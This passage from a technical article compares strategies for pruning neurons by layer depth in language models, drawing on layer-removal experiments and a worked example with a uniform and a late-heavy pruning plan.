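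For several layers, the model's perplexity after retraining was lower than that of the undamaged model, so retraining may have improved the model's fit to such a small test. Wietrzykowski also reports exactly zero damage for the first and last layers and labels both redundant. Each has only one neighbour, so they probably kept their own weights in that test. But when he added noise to the last layer, perplexity rose to 1,289. The nine layers he labelled redundant include these two, so the collapse he saw after removing all nine is weak evidence about the other seven.

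State-space models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention, show a clearer division by depth. In *S4oP*, Deano, Ziche and Bombieri (2026) removed nearly all the channels, the model's parallel units, from one layer at a time. In a four-layer classifier of film reviews, pruning the first layer reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 52.1%, while pruning any other layer barely changed it. Their pruning rule therefore removes twice as many channels from each layer as from the one before. These networks are small and don't generate text, so the rule is not a safe default for a language model.

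### The same cut in two places

Suppose a developer wants to remove 80,000 neurons, or a quarter of the total, from a hypothetical model with 32 layers of 10,000 neurons each. The developer could remove them evenly across the layers or mostly from the second half. The second plan would spare the last layer, which in most language models is hard to delete without harming the model.

| Layers | Uniform plan: neurons removed per layer | Late-heavy plan: neurons removed per layer |
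|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 17–31 | 2,500 | 4,800 |
| 32 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Total removed | 80,000 | 80,000 |

The late-heavy plan would probably do at least as well on a recognition test like MMLU. Llama 2 models kept their MMLU scores after losing many whole layers from this region, whereas this plan keeps 52% of the neurons and all of the attention in each of those layers. The prediction is less certain for HellaSwag, because late MLPs mattered much more on that test in Tyukin and colleagues' experiments.

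For generated text, neither plan looks safe, and the better one may depend on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, math performance fell most when Song and colleagues deleted early and middle layers. This is evidence against the uniform plan, which removes five times as many neurons from the first half as the late-heavy plan does. In Qwen3 8B, deleting a layer two thirds of the way up was among the most harmful changes, which is evidence against the late-heavy plan. However, these experiments deleted whole layers, while the two plans remove only some of the neurons in a layer, and none of the experiments compared the plans on generated text.

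Dead neurons could change the choice. If the first layer had dead neurons at OPT 6.7B's rate, 2,335 of the 2,500 neurons that the uniform plan removes there could be dead, and the cut would do almost no harm. At Llama 2 7B's rate, only five would be dead. A developer should therefore remove dead neurons first, wherever they are, and divide only the rest of the budget by depth. The training experiments support protecting the middle of the stack in that second step, but the advantage is small, so the developer should choose by testing both plans on the model's intended task, including long written answers.
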